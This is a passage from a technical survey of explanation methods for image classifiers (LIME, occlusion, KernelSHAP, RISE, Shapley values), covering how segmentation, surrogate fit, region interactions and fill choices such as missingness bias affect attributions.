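LIME picks out the right superpixels in every row, but the size of the coefficients depends on where the superpixel borders fall. If a border moves so that a few pixels of the shape land in a neighbouring superpixel, the original superpixel's coefficient drops from 1 to 1/2, and the neighbour also gets 1/2. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this happens however small that part of the shape is.

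The effect grows quickly as a shape covers more superpixels. If it covers ten, LIME gives each a coefficient of 1/512, or about 0.002, although hiding any one of them drops the score from 1 to 0. In a real image, sampling noise would obscure coefficients that small. KernelSHAP would give each superpixel 1/10. A user who sees only small LIME coefficients can't tell whether those regions have no effect on the score or the score depends on many of them together.

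### Reporting the fit with the coefficients

The weighted R² helps with this problem. It is a measure of fidelity on a fixed scale:

R² = 1 − (weighted sum of squared prediction errors) / (weighted sum of squared deviations of the score from its weighted average)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate predicts every masked image perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score every time. In the three-superpixel case, the constant is −0.25 and the coefficients add up to 0.75, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 for the intact image, which the classifier scores 1. The overlay would still look convincing, with three equal patches in the right places. Showing the R² of 0.43 next to it would let the user see that a sum of separate effects does not explain most of the variation in the classifier's scores.

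R² usually comes from the same masks used to fit the surrogate, which inflates it when the surrogate has many coefficients. With 1,000 masks, even if the classifier's score were pure noise, R² would be about 0.06 for 60 superpixels and about 0.30 for 300. Testing the surrogate on new masks avoids this.

A low R² means that the coefficients are a poor summary, but a high R² does not guarantee a good explanation, because R² only measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the masked images. If the fill distorts the classifier's output, the surrogate can fit that distorted output accurately.

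### Trees in place of the linear model

*LIMEtree* (2020) replaces the linear model with a regression tree. The tree repeatedly splits the masked images by whether a given superpixel is visible, and the final groups are called leaves. For each leaf, it predicts the average score of the images in it. The detector that needs two superpixels takes only two splits. The first separates the images where the first superpixel is hidden, which all score 0. The second divides the remaining images by whether the second superpixel is visible, and they score 1 if it is and 0 if not. These three leaves reproduce the classifier exactly, whereas the best linear model has an R² of 0.67.

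A large enough tree can express any interaction. With one leaf for every mask, it matches the classifier on all of them, but an image with *d* regions then needs 2^*d* leaves, or 1,024 for 10 regions. A tree that people can read has to be much smaller, so the user still needs a measure of how well it fits the classifier.

The LIMEtree paper focuses on images with several plausible classes. LIME explains each class with a separate linear model, and the explanations can seem to contradict each other. LIMEtree uses one tree for all the chosen classes, so every leaf lists their scores under the same conditions. For the brain scan, a leaf might give scores of 0.7 for "glioma" and 0.2 for "meningioma" when region A is visible and region B is hidden. This is easier to check than two overlays, because the user can hide region B and run the classifier. However, a tree does not directly provide one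 number per region, so it can't replace LIME when someone needs a ranking or a heatmap.

### Differences between runs

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort LIME's known problems into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, using more masks makes the coefficients more stable but takes longer.

A poor fit also makes the ranking of superpixels less stable between runs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 1,000 masks and the surrogate's R² is 0.5. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 0.21, and each coefficient has a standard error of about 2 × 0.21 / √1,000 = 0.013. If the true coefficients of two superpixels differ by 0.01, the weaker one will rank above the stronger one in about three runs out of ten. With an R² of 0.9, this would happen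 in about one run out of eight.

The five highlighted superpixels can therefore differ from run to run even when the coefficients hardly change. *Green LIME* (2025) warns that repeated runs can give conflicting results, which is a problem for a method meant to increase trust in a model. Some variants run LIME many times and compute statistics over the runs, but *Green LIME* objects to the time and energy this takes, given how many people use the method. Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same picture every time, but the user then sees only one of the many possible results and can't tell how typical it is.

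### How the superpixels decide the answer

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of segmentation methods. They trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells and marked the most relevant area by hand in each test image. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between the marked area and LIME's top superpixel, again with the Jaccard index.

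| Segmentation | Average overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The classifier was the same in every row. Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, so the high values partly reflect a search for parasite-shaped superpixels. The comparison also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier. It does show that quickshift's default settings can produce a very different explanation of the same network, and that tuning quickshift removes most of that difference.

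Quickshift can also leave a thin rim of an object outside the object's superpixel. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) shows this in a photograph of rose hips. When an image generator filled the hidden superpixels, it redrew the fruit from the remaining rims, and the classifier's score stayed high. Widening the hidden area by 8 pixels removed the rims, and the score dropped sharply.

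One remedy is to let a person draw the regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user outline an object or upload a ready-made outline. The tool divides the inside and outside into superpixels separately, so none crosses the outline, and the user chooses how many each side has. In one photograph of a skin lesion, default LIME had divided the lesion into just two pieces and the surrounding skin into many small ones, although a doctor would want the most detail in the lesion.

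A fixed outline also makes the explanation less sensitive to noise in the image, which can otherwise change the superpixels. Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and compared the explanations before and after. With strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, while with little noise both changed about as much. Ten simple images are weak evidence for medical scans, though. The tool also depends on the user, who will not outline a lesion they overlook.

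Even with better regions, a LIME coefficient can show that a region matters but not which property of the region is responsible. LIMEcraft therefore lets the user edit the outlined area. In one test, the network labelled a lesion "melanocytic nevi" (common moles) with a probability of 55%. Changing the lesion's colour led the network to predict benign keratosis instead, with a probability of 99.8%.

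In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of segmentation more thoroughly. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared quickshift and SLIC with regular grids and with boxes around each piece of text found by text-recognition software. All segmentations used a black fill and the same kernel distance, which was not LIME's default.

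In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same image, where 1 means an identical ranking. The last column shows the symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion area minus the deletion area and averages zero for random rankings.

| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.01 |
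| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.29 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.73 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.46 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.18 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.18 |

On these documents, quickshift's rankings changed a lot between runs and were hardly better than random. Its low deletion area would be a good result by itself, but its insertion area was almost as low, which suggests that black patches ruined the prediction whatever the order. Consistency fell as the number of regions rose, because the same masks then had to determine more coefficients. Text boxes combined with a very fine grid were less consistent than SLIC, so following the page layout does not help if there are too many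 regions.

The surrogate that treats the rest of the page as one region has the highest R² in the table, but its ranking of regions did worse than a random one. Its predictions for the masked pages had comparatively high fidelity, but its coefficients were not a faithful guide to which regions to remove first.

The strong result for text boxes alone needs some caution because those boxes leave the blank parts of the page outside the segmentation. If these parts stay visible throughout, the insertion test starts from an easier image than a completely black one.

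Telnoff and colleagues also looked for a known flaw in this document collection. Many pages carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on it. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked it among the top five regions only 5 times. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. A user who relied on SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut on those pages. However, this comparison covers only pages where text boxes had succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

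Segmentation foundation models, which are large networks trained to outline objects in many kinds of images, can also supply the regions. Telnoff and colleagues cite *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2025), which combines LIME with these models. Lindl and colleagues describe a related method that uses outlines from the Segment Anything model on drone photographs for ecological monitoring. Such outlines follow whole objects or their parts, so they avoid superpixels that mix an animal with the grass behind it. But a classifier may rely on a texture or a patch of background, and object-based segmentation can merge that evidence into a much larger region, as SLIC did with the codes.

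## When the two methods agree and when they differ

Moving the region borders can change an attribution with either method. But even with the same regions, fill and classifier, occlusion and LIME can give different attributions, mostly because they calculate attributions from different sets of masked images.

### The same linear fit on different masks

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight explanation methods all fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion do this by switching parts of the input on and off, while the other five use gradients or add random noise to the input values. The first three methods choose the linear model's coefficients to minimise the average squared error over a set of masked images, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood.

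| Method | Masked images that count | What the linear model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | random combinations, with more weight when fewer regions are hidden | the score |
| KernelSHAP | all combinations, with the most weight when very few regions are shown or hidden | the score |
| Occlusion | images with exactly one region hidden, all weighted equally | the drop in the score |

For LIME and KernelSHAP, this result nearly restates their definitions. Occlusion also meets the definition, though trivially, even though it does not look like model fitting. When only region A is hidden, the linear model predicts a drop equal to A's coefficient, so the best coefficient is the observed drop. Because each coefficient has only one data point to match, the fit is always perfect, and occlusion has no counterpart to LIME's R² that could warn the user of a poor summary.

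On-off methods also miss how the output behaves when an input is partly hidden. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies an input by a weight and returns the sine of the product. If the product is a multiple of π, the output is zero for both the original input and an input of zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion then assign the input no influence, although the output rises and falls for values in between.

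For a linear classifier and a fill value of zero, all three methods return each input's weight multiplied by its value. This product tells a user how much a region added to the score, compared with a black patch. Han and colleagues nevertheless count the result as a failure to recover the classifier, because it is not the weight itself.

### How the kernel turns LIME into occlusion or RISE

Covert and colleagues show that LIME without its penalty on large coefficients reproduces several other methods if the user picks the right kernel. With its own kernel, LIME approaches two of these methods as the bandwidth changes.

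As the bandwidth shrinks, masks that hide several regions lose their weight much faster than masks that hide one. In a grid of 49 regions with a bandwidth of 0.005, a mask that hides two regions has about 1/600 of the weight of a mask that hides one, and the ratio tends to zero as the bandwidth shrinks further. In the limit, only the intact image and the 49 images with one hidden region affect the fit. That makes 50 images for 50 unknowns (49 coefficients and a constant), so the linear model can match all of them exactly:

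constant + all coefficients = score of the intact image

constant + all coefficients except A's = score with A hidden

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A's coefficient = score of the intact image − score with A hidden

which is A's occlusion value.

As the bandwidth grows, all masks come to count equally. Every other region is then visible in half of the masks that show A and in half of the masks that hide it, so the separate effects of the other regions cancel out when we compare the two groups:

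A's coefficient = average score with A visible − average score with A hidden

Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value. It is the wide-kernel limit of LIME that Garreau and Mardaoui derived, and it equals twice the RISE value minus a baseline. The baseline is the same for every region, so wide-kernel LIME and RISE rank the regions in the same order if RISE uses enough binary masks.

Covert and colleagues also describe a kernel that gives weight only to the fully hidden image and the images showing one region. With this kernel, each region's coefficient is the change in the score when that region alone is revealed. All of these values, and the Shapley value, are averages of the change in the score when a region is revealed, but they differ in which other regions are visible at the time.

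| Value | Other regions visible when the effect is measured |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | all of them |
| Showing one region alone | none of them |
| LIME with a very wide kernel | every combination, weighted equally |
| Shapley value | every number of regions weighted equally, then every combination of that size |

The four values can differ only when regions interact, meaning that the change in score from revealing one region depends on which others are visible. Regions A, B and C in the scan did not interact, so occlusion and both surrogates gave 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

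In practice, narrowing the bandwidth does not turn ordinary LIME into occlusion, because LIME's random masks almost never hide just one superpixel. A narrow kernel also gives nearly all the sampled masks a weight close to zero. Errors on those masks add almost nothing to the loss, so the regularization penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

### Two classifiers that need opposite explanations

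A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Two classifiers score a scan for "tumor". The scan has regions A, B and C, but C doesn't affect either classifier's score. The OR classifier gives 0.9 if A or B is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The AND classifier gives 0.9 only if both A and B are visible.

| Regions shown | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
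| OR | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AND | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both classifiers score the intact scan 0.9 and the fully hidden one 0.1. The methods give these attributions for A, B and C, in that order:

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| LIME with a very wide kernel | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
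| RISE | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |

Occlusion gives A zero for the OR classifier, because hiding A leaves B in view and the score stays at 0.9. B gets zero for the same reason. Hiding either one from the AND classifier lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8.

In the LIME calculation, the OR classifier's average score is 0.9 over the four masks that show A and 0.5 over the four that hide it. The AND classifier's averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so the difference is 0.4 for both classifiers.

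For the OR classifier, A raises the score by 0.8 if it appears before B and otherwise adds nothing. For the AND classifier, A raises the score by 0.8 only if it appears after B. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so A's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders, is 0.4 for both classifiers.

RISE gives higher values for OR than for AND, but only because the average score over all masks is 0.7 for OR and 0.3 for AND. A's value is 0.2 higher than C's in both cases. A heatmap scaled from the lowest value to the highest would look identical for the two classifiers.

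R² doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either. For OR, the LIME surrogate has a constant of 0.3 and predicts 0.3, 0.7 or 1.1 when neither, one or both of A and B are visible. For AND, the constant is −0.1 and the predictions are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Every prediction is off by exactly 0.2, so the average squared error is 0.04. The variance of the score is 0.12 in both cases, which gives an R² of 1 − 0.04/0.12 = 2/3. This means that a sum of separate effects leaves out a third of the variation, but it doesn't show the user what is left out. The constant and the signs of the errors differ between the classifiers, but the usual overlay shows neither.

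LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25 gives values between those of occlusion and the wide kernel. If the scan has only these three regions, A and B each get 0.18 for OR and 0.62 for AND, so the explanations look quite different. C gets about −0.006 for OR and 0.006 for AND, because an arbitrary kernel does not guarantee that a region with no effect gets zero, as Covert and colleagues note. If the scan has 60 superpixels and the other 58 have no effect, the default kernel acts almost like a very wide one. A and B then each get roughly 0.39 for OR and 0.41 for AND, a difference that sampling noise would often obscure.

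### Reading the values with interactions in mind

As with the scan that showed two separate tumors, a user who sees only the occlusion map for the OR classifier might conclude that no region matters, although the label depends entirely on A and B. A user who sees the LIME or Shapley values would learn that A and B matter and C does not, but not whether the classifier needs both A and B or just one of them. This affects what a doctor would check, because if one of the two regions turns out to be an imaging artefact, the other is enough to support the OR classifier's label but not the AND classifier's.

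Showing A alone distinguishes the two classifiers here, since the OR classifier gives a score of 0.9 and the AND classifier gives 0.1. In general, a user can measure both how much the score drops when a region is hidden and how much it rises when the region is shown alone. A small drop with a large rise suggests that other regions can replace the region, while a large drop with a small rise suggests that its effect depends on other regions. For a 7 by 7 grid, this takes 100 runs: 49 with one region hidden, 49 with one region shown, one on the intact image and one on the fully hidden image. However, an image with one visible region and 48 filled ones looks very unlike a normal picture, so the classifier's response to it may be unreliable.

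The check can also fail when three or more regions interact. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9 if at least two of the regions A, B and C are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one region leaves two visible, and showing one region alone is not enough to raise the score, so both tests give zero for every region. LIME with a wide kernel gives each region 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.27 each, because a region changes the score only when it is the second of the three to appear. LIME and Shapley values agreed for OR and AND, but they differ here. The LIME coefficients add up to 1.2, while the Shapley values add up to 0.8, which is the difference in score between the intact and the fully hidden scan.

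Real image classifiers also differ in whether they behave more like AND or OR. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran explanation algorithms over a whole dataset and compared the number and nature of the explanations for each network. They call a network compositional if it considers many parts of the image jointly, which resembles AND, and disjunctive if several small sets of parts can each produce a confident prediction, which resembles OR. Older convolutional networks, which build their answer from small local filters, were more disjunctive. Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, were more compositional, and so was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

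The type of normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, seemed especially important. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many images at once, made networks less compositional, while group and layer normalisation made them more so. These results suggest caution when comparing occlusion maps across kinds of network. An older convolutional network's map may be fainter because more alternative regions can support its classification, not because it relies less on the highlighted region.

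Covert and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside images. They explained one prediction from a model that uses 12 facts about a person to predict whether their income exceeds $50,000. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and adding single features gave similar attributions, but removing single features gave different ones. They suggest that the output may be saturated when most features are present, so removing one has little effect. RISE's average also differed strongly from the others, as expected, because it includes the average score.

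### The no-free-lunch theorem

Since the methods fit the same kind of model to different masked images, one could ask which of them is best overall. Han and colleagues answer with a no-free-lunch theorem. It first defines the distance between the classifier and the linear models:

distance = the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs

By the theorem, however well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least this distance.

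The OR classifier illustrates this if we treat its eight masked images as all the possible inputs and measure the absolute error. A linear model's predictions for "none" and "A and B" must have the same sum as its predictions for "A" and "B", but the classifier's scores add up to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The gap of 0.8 must be spread across four images, so at least one prediction is off by 0.2 or more. Wide-kernel LIME achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.2 on every image. The linear model corresponding to occlusion has a constant of 0.9 and coefficients of zero. It is exact for the intact scan and for every scan with one hidden region, but off by 0.8 when A and B are both hidden.

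The proof finds the input on which the explanation does worst, then builds a neighbourhood along the straight line from the original input to that one. For images, the worst input might be a meaningless pattern or a picture of something else, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails on any masked images a user would care about. It also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good. Once the user has chosen a neighbourhood, the best explanation is by definition the linear model fitted to it, and a method built for a different neighbourhood may do worse. If the classifier is itself linear in the regions, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

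The theorem concerns only how well an explanation predicts the classifier's output. Sarpong and Commey pair it with an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about properties that no attribution method can have all at once. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different explanations of the same prediction. Han and colleagues' work explains some of this disagreement, because methods that fit different masked inputs need not agree when the classifier's input features interact.

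The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained linear models and neural networks on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on credit applicants. They explained 100 predictions for each, changed the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed, which should be little if the method is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, two gradient methods did best. None of these experiments used images, but the same reasoning suggests that deletion and insertion tests, which replace pixels with a fill, favour methods that hide regions over gradient methods.

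### Exchanging the last step on real photographs

The theory predicts that LIME and RISE rank regions alike when all masks count equally and there are enough of them, but not how many masks are enough or how much the last step matters compared with the rest of the procedure. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that users can combine any way of removing features with any way of summarising their influence, and that every untried combination is a workable new method. In their SRG comparison, Pihlgren and Främling tested such combinations in over 300 versions of the procedure, running the classifiers almost a billion times.

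Their version of LIME gives all masks equal weight, so it corresponds to the wide-kernel limit. The table shows the SRG in percent, averaged over the three networks and several kinds of region and smoothing.

| Masks | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| each region hidden once | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| each region shown alone once | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 50 random masks | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
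| 400 random masks | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

With thousands of random masks, LIME and RISE give nearly equal results, as the theory predicts. The ties in the first two rows also follow from the formulas. If each region is hidden once, LIME's coefficients are the occlusion values. For each region, RISE averages all the scores except the one where that region was hidden, so the region that lowers the score most when hidden still ranks first.

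With 50 random masks, the surrogate has as many unknowns as scores to match, so it usually fits every score exactly. Any part of a score that comes from interactions therefore ends up in the coefficients, often greatly magnified because random masks overlap irregularly. RISE avoids this because it averages about 25 scores for each region instead of solving for all the regions together.

LIME has just as many unknowns in the first row and scores 13.3, so their number alone does not cause the failure. In that row, each mask isolates one coefficient, and nothing gets magnified. A user limited to 50 runs would do better to hide each region once or average over random masks than to fit a surrogate to 50 random masks.

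LIME should have a smaller squared error than RISE when the number of masks, *n*, exceeds roughly 50/R², where R² is the share of the variance that LIME's fit explains. For an R² of 0.5, the threshold is about 100 masks. In RISE, the effects of all the other regions act as noise. LIME's fit accounts for the additive part of those effects, so only 1 − R² of the variance remains as noise, but the fit uses about 50 masks to determine its parameters. The squared error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*n* for RISE and (1 − R²)/(*n* − 50) for LIME. The threshold is consistent with the table, where RISE leads at 50 masks and LIME leads slightly at 400.

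The KernelSHAP column warrants more caution because Pihlgren and Främling weight the regression in a nonstandard way. They multiply the scores and masks by the kernel but leave the intercept unweighted, whereas standard weighted least squares multiplies all three by the square root of the kernel. The 24.0 therefore applies only to their version, and the standard one might do better or worse.

### Regions and smoothing compared with the formula

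Pihlgren and Främling also varied the regions and the smoothing. Their masks fade at the edges, so the fill replaces the original image most completely at the centre of a hidden region and only partly near its border. They either gave all the pixels in a region the same value, or gave each pixel an average of the values of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask affected that pixel. The values in the next table are lower because they are averaged over all the ways of drawing masks, including the ones that work badly.

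| Regions | Values assigned to | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | whole regions | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 7 × 7 grid | single pixels | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC superpixels | whole regions | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC superpixels | single pixels | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Going from the top row to the bottom row adds 3.0 to 3.7 points for each method. Methods in the same row differ by at most 1.2 points, and by only 0.6 with SLIC and pixel values. The number of masks matters even more, since RISE gains 9.6 points when it goes from 50 random masks to several thousand.

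The formula matters little on average, but LIME's performance drops sharply with 50 random masks, which the averages don't show. SLIC's advantage may also depend on the images. On the scanned documents that Telnoff and colleagues tested, a coarse grid did better than SLIC.

Pihlgren and Främling tested only AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2016. If newer networks combine evidence from more parts of the image, as Jiang and colleagues' findings suggest, a linear surrogate could fit them less well, and the gap between the formulas could change. They also used only SRG, and used a plain colour both to compute the explanations and to test them. A different fill, or a test with people, could change the ranking.

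## What replaces a hidden region, and the errors this causes

The plain colour that Pihlgren and Främling used is one of several possible fills. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so any method that hides regions of an image must replace them with something. Text is easier because deleting a word leaves a shorter sentence that a language model can still process.

| Fill | What the program does with the region | Main problem |
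|---|---|---|
| Black | sets every pixel to zero | dark, hard-edged patches are rare in ordinary images |
| Mean colour | uses the average colour of the region or of the training images | a region that already has this colour does not change |
| Blur | smooths the region | coarse shapes and colours stay visible |
| Noise | inserts random values | the noise adds a texture of its own, and results vary between draws |
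| Generated content | inserts new content from an image generator | the result depends on a second model |
| Dropped tokens | leaves the region out of the computation | this needs a transformer and access to its internal steps |

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) finds no clear justification for treating any of the usual pixel fills as equivalent to missing information. Black is popular because its pixel value is zero, which adds nothing to the output of a simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight. This argument fails if the model also adds constants, or if only part of the image is black.

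### Fills that leave the region unchanged

By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its own mean colour. This leaves a uniform superpixel, such as a patch of clear sky, unchanged. Hiding it therefore doesn't change the classifier's score, so its coefficient is near zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers shows the size of the error. Suppose a superpixel has 400 pixels, each with a value of 0.5 and a classifier weight of 0.002. With a black fill, the superpixel's coefficient is 400 × 0.002 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.4. With the superpixel's mean as the fill, the coefficient is 400 × 0.002 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

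Occlusion and KernelSHAP make the same error with the same fill. A black fill also causes it wherever the image is already black, as in the margins of many brain scans. If a network recognised the source of a scan partly by its black margins, blacking them out would not reveal this. A user can detect the problem by measuring how much hiding each region changes its pixels. If they hardly change, an attribution near zero doesn't measure the region's importance, and the user needs a different fill.

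### Fills that change the prediction by themselves

A black patch can also cause the opposite error, in which the classifier's output changes even though the patch covers nothing relevant, because the image no longer resembles the training data. Jain and colleagues introduced the term "missingness bias" for this kind of distortion.

Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As more patches went black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after random patches went black. That label fits the pattern of black squares better than it fits the visible parts of the flatworm.

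Lost information could explain some of these changes, but the network's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches went black first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

The choice of what replaces a hidden region is a bigger concern for LIME than for occlusion, because LIME's masks hide about half the image, while occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid hides about 2% of it at a time. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the lists of top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would.

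One test blacked out the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own LIME explanations did no better than random ones, because black patches changed the prediction wherever they were placed. The test therefore couldn't show whether the explanations were faithful.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out reduced the bias, and LIME explanations of the retrained network then did better than the others in the removal test. However, retraining produces a new network, which may rely on different evidence than the network the user wanted to explain.

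### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with some patches missing. It cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens. To remove 50 patches, the program passes only the other 146 tokens through the network.

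Jain and colleagues tested this on ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it often kept its original label even when large parts of the image were missing. When the label changed, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. LIME explanations of this network can't depend on the fill colour because there is no fill. In the removal test, removing regions picked by the network's own explanations changed its predictions faster than removing regions picked at random or by explanations made for ResNet-50.

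The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, so it doesn't show how much each change contributes. Later experiments on brain scans found that a transformer can still have missingness bias when patches are blacked out instead of dropped. Dropping patches also requires changing the network's internal computation, which a user with black-box access can't do.

### A brain-scan classifier that drifts towards "healthy"

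Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to classify brain MRI scans and then blacked out patches of the scans. The network correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible. Across the dataset, its predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when the blacked-out patches did not include the central ones most likely to contain a tumor.

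Such a drift can distort an attribution. Suppose a scan has 49 regions, one of which contains the tumor. Hiding that region lowers the "tumor" score by 0.32, and hiding any other region lowers it by 0.01 because of the fill alone. If these effects are additive, the score falls from 0.9 for the intact scan to 0.1 for the fully hidden one. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP then all give the tumor region 0.32 and the others 0.01 each. The ranking is right, but the 48 irrelevant regions together account for 0.48 of the total drop of 0.8. The ranking can also be wrong if the fill affects some regions more than others, or if a few black patches are enough to change the prediction.

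Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

missingness bias = sum over all classes of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

Here *p* is the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to a class, and *q* is the share of masked images it assigns to that class. The bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies is from another, which is zero when they match. If a classifier assigns a quarter of the clean scans to each of four classes, but assigns 70% of the masked scans to "no tumor" and 10% to each of the other three, the bias is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.45.

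The measure misses errors that cancel out. If as many scans switch from "tumor" to "healthy" as switch the other way, the class frequencies stay the same and the bias is zero. The measure also counts some changes that the fill did not cause. When nearly the whole image is hidden, even an ideal classifier would have little information and would often choose the most common class.

### Correcting the outputs: MCal

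Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits:

corrected logits = *W* × original logits + *b*

For four classes, *W* is a table of 16 numbers and *b* is a list of four. The program fits them on pairs of clean and masked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the network's original prediction for the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a false optimum. Fitting took at most five seconds in the paper's tests. The paper recommends a separate correction for each fraction of the image that is hidden, because the bias changes with that fraction.

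For example, suppose a masked scan that still shows a tumor has logits of 2.0 for "tumor" and 2.6 for "healthy". If the classifier tends to give "tumor" too low a logit on masked scans, the correction might add 1.0 to that logit, raising it to 3.0 and changing the label back to "tumor".

Sridhar and colleagues ran experiments on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). They also tested a language model on two sets of medical exam questions, and decision-tree models on three tables of patient data. They compared MCal with other fills, retraining, changes to the model's architecture and two simpler corrections of the outputs.

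On one of the three image datasets, the average bias across masking rates was 0.170 for the unmodified network and 0.009 with MCal. Filling hidden regions with the dataset's mean colour gave 0.097, and a transformer modified to ignore hidden patches gave 0.150. Retraining the network on masked images also worked well, with a bias of 0.0007 on brain MRI, 0.027 on CheXpert and 0.022 on BreakHis.

The 0.150 for the modified transformer is surprisingly high, given that Jain and colleagues found dropping tokens so effective. Differences in the data could explain this, since medical datasets have far fewer classes than ImageNet. The measure may also contribute, because Sridhar and colleagues hid up to 15 of every 16 patches, and losing that much information would shift the class frequencies on its own.

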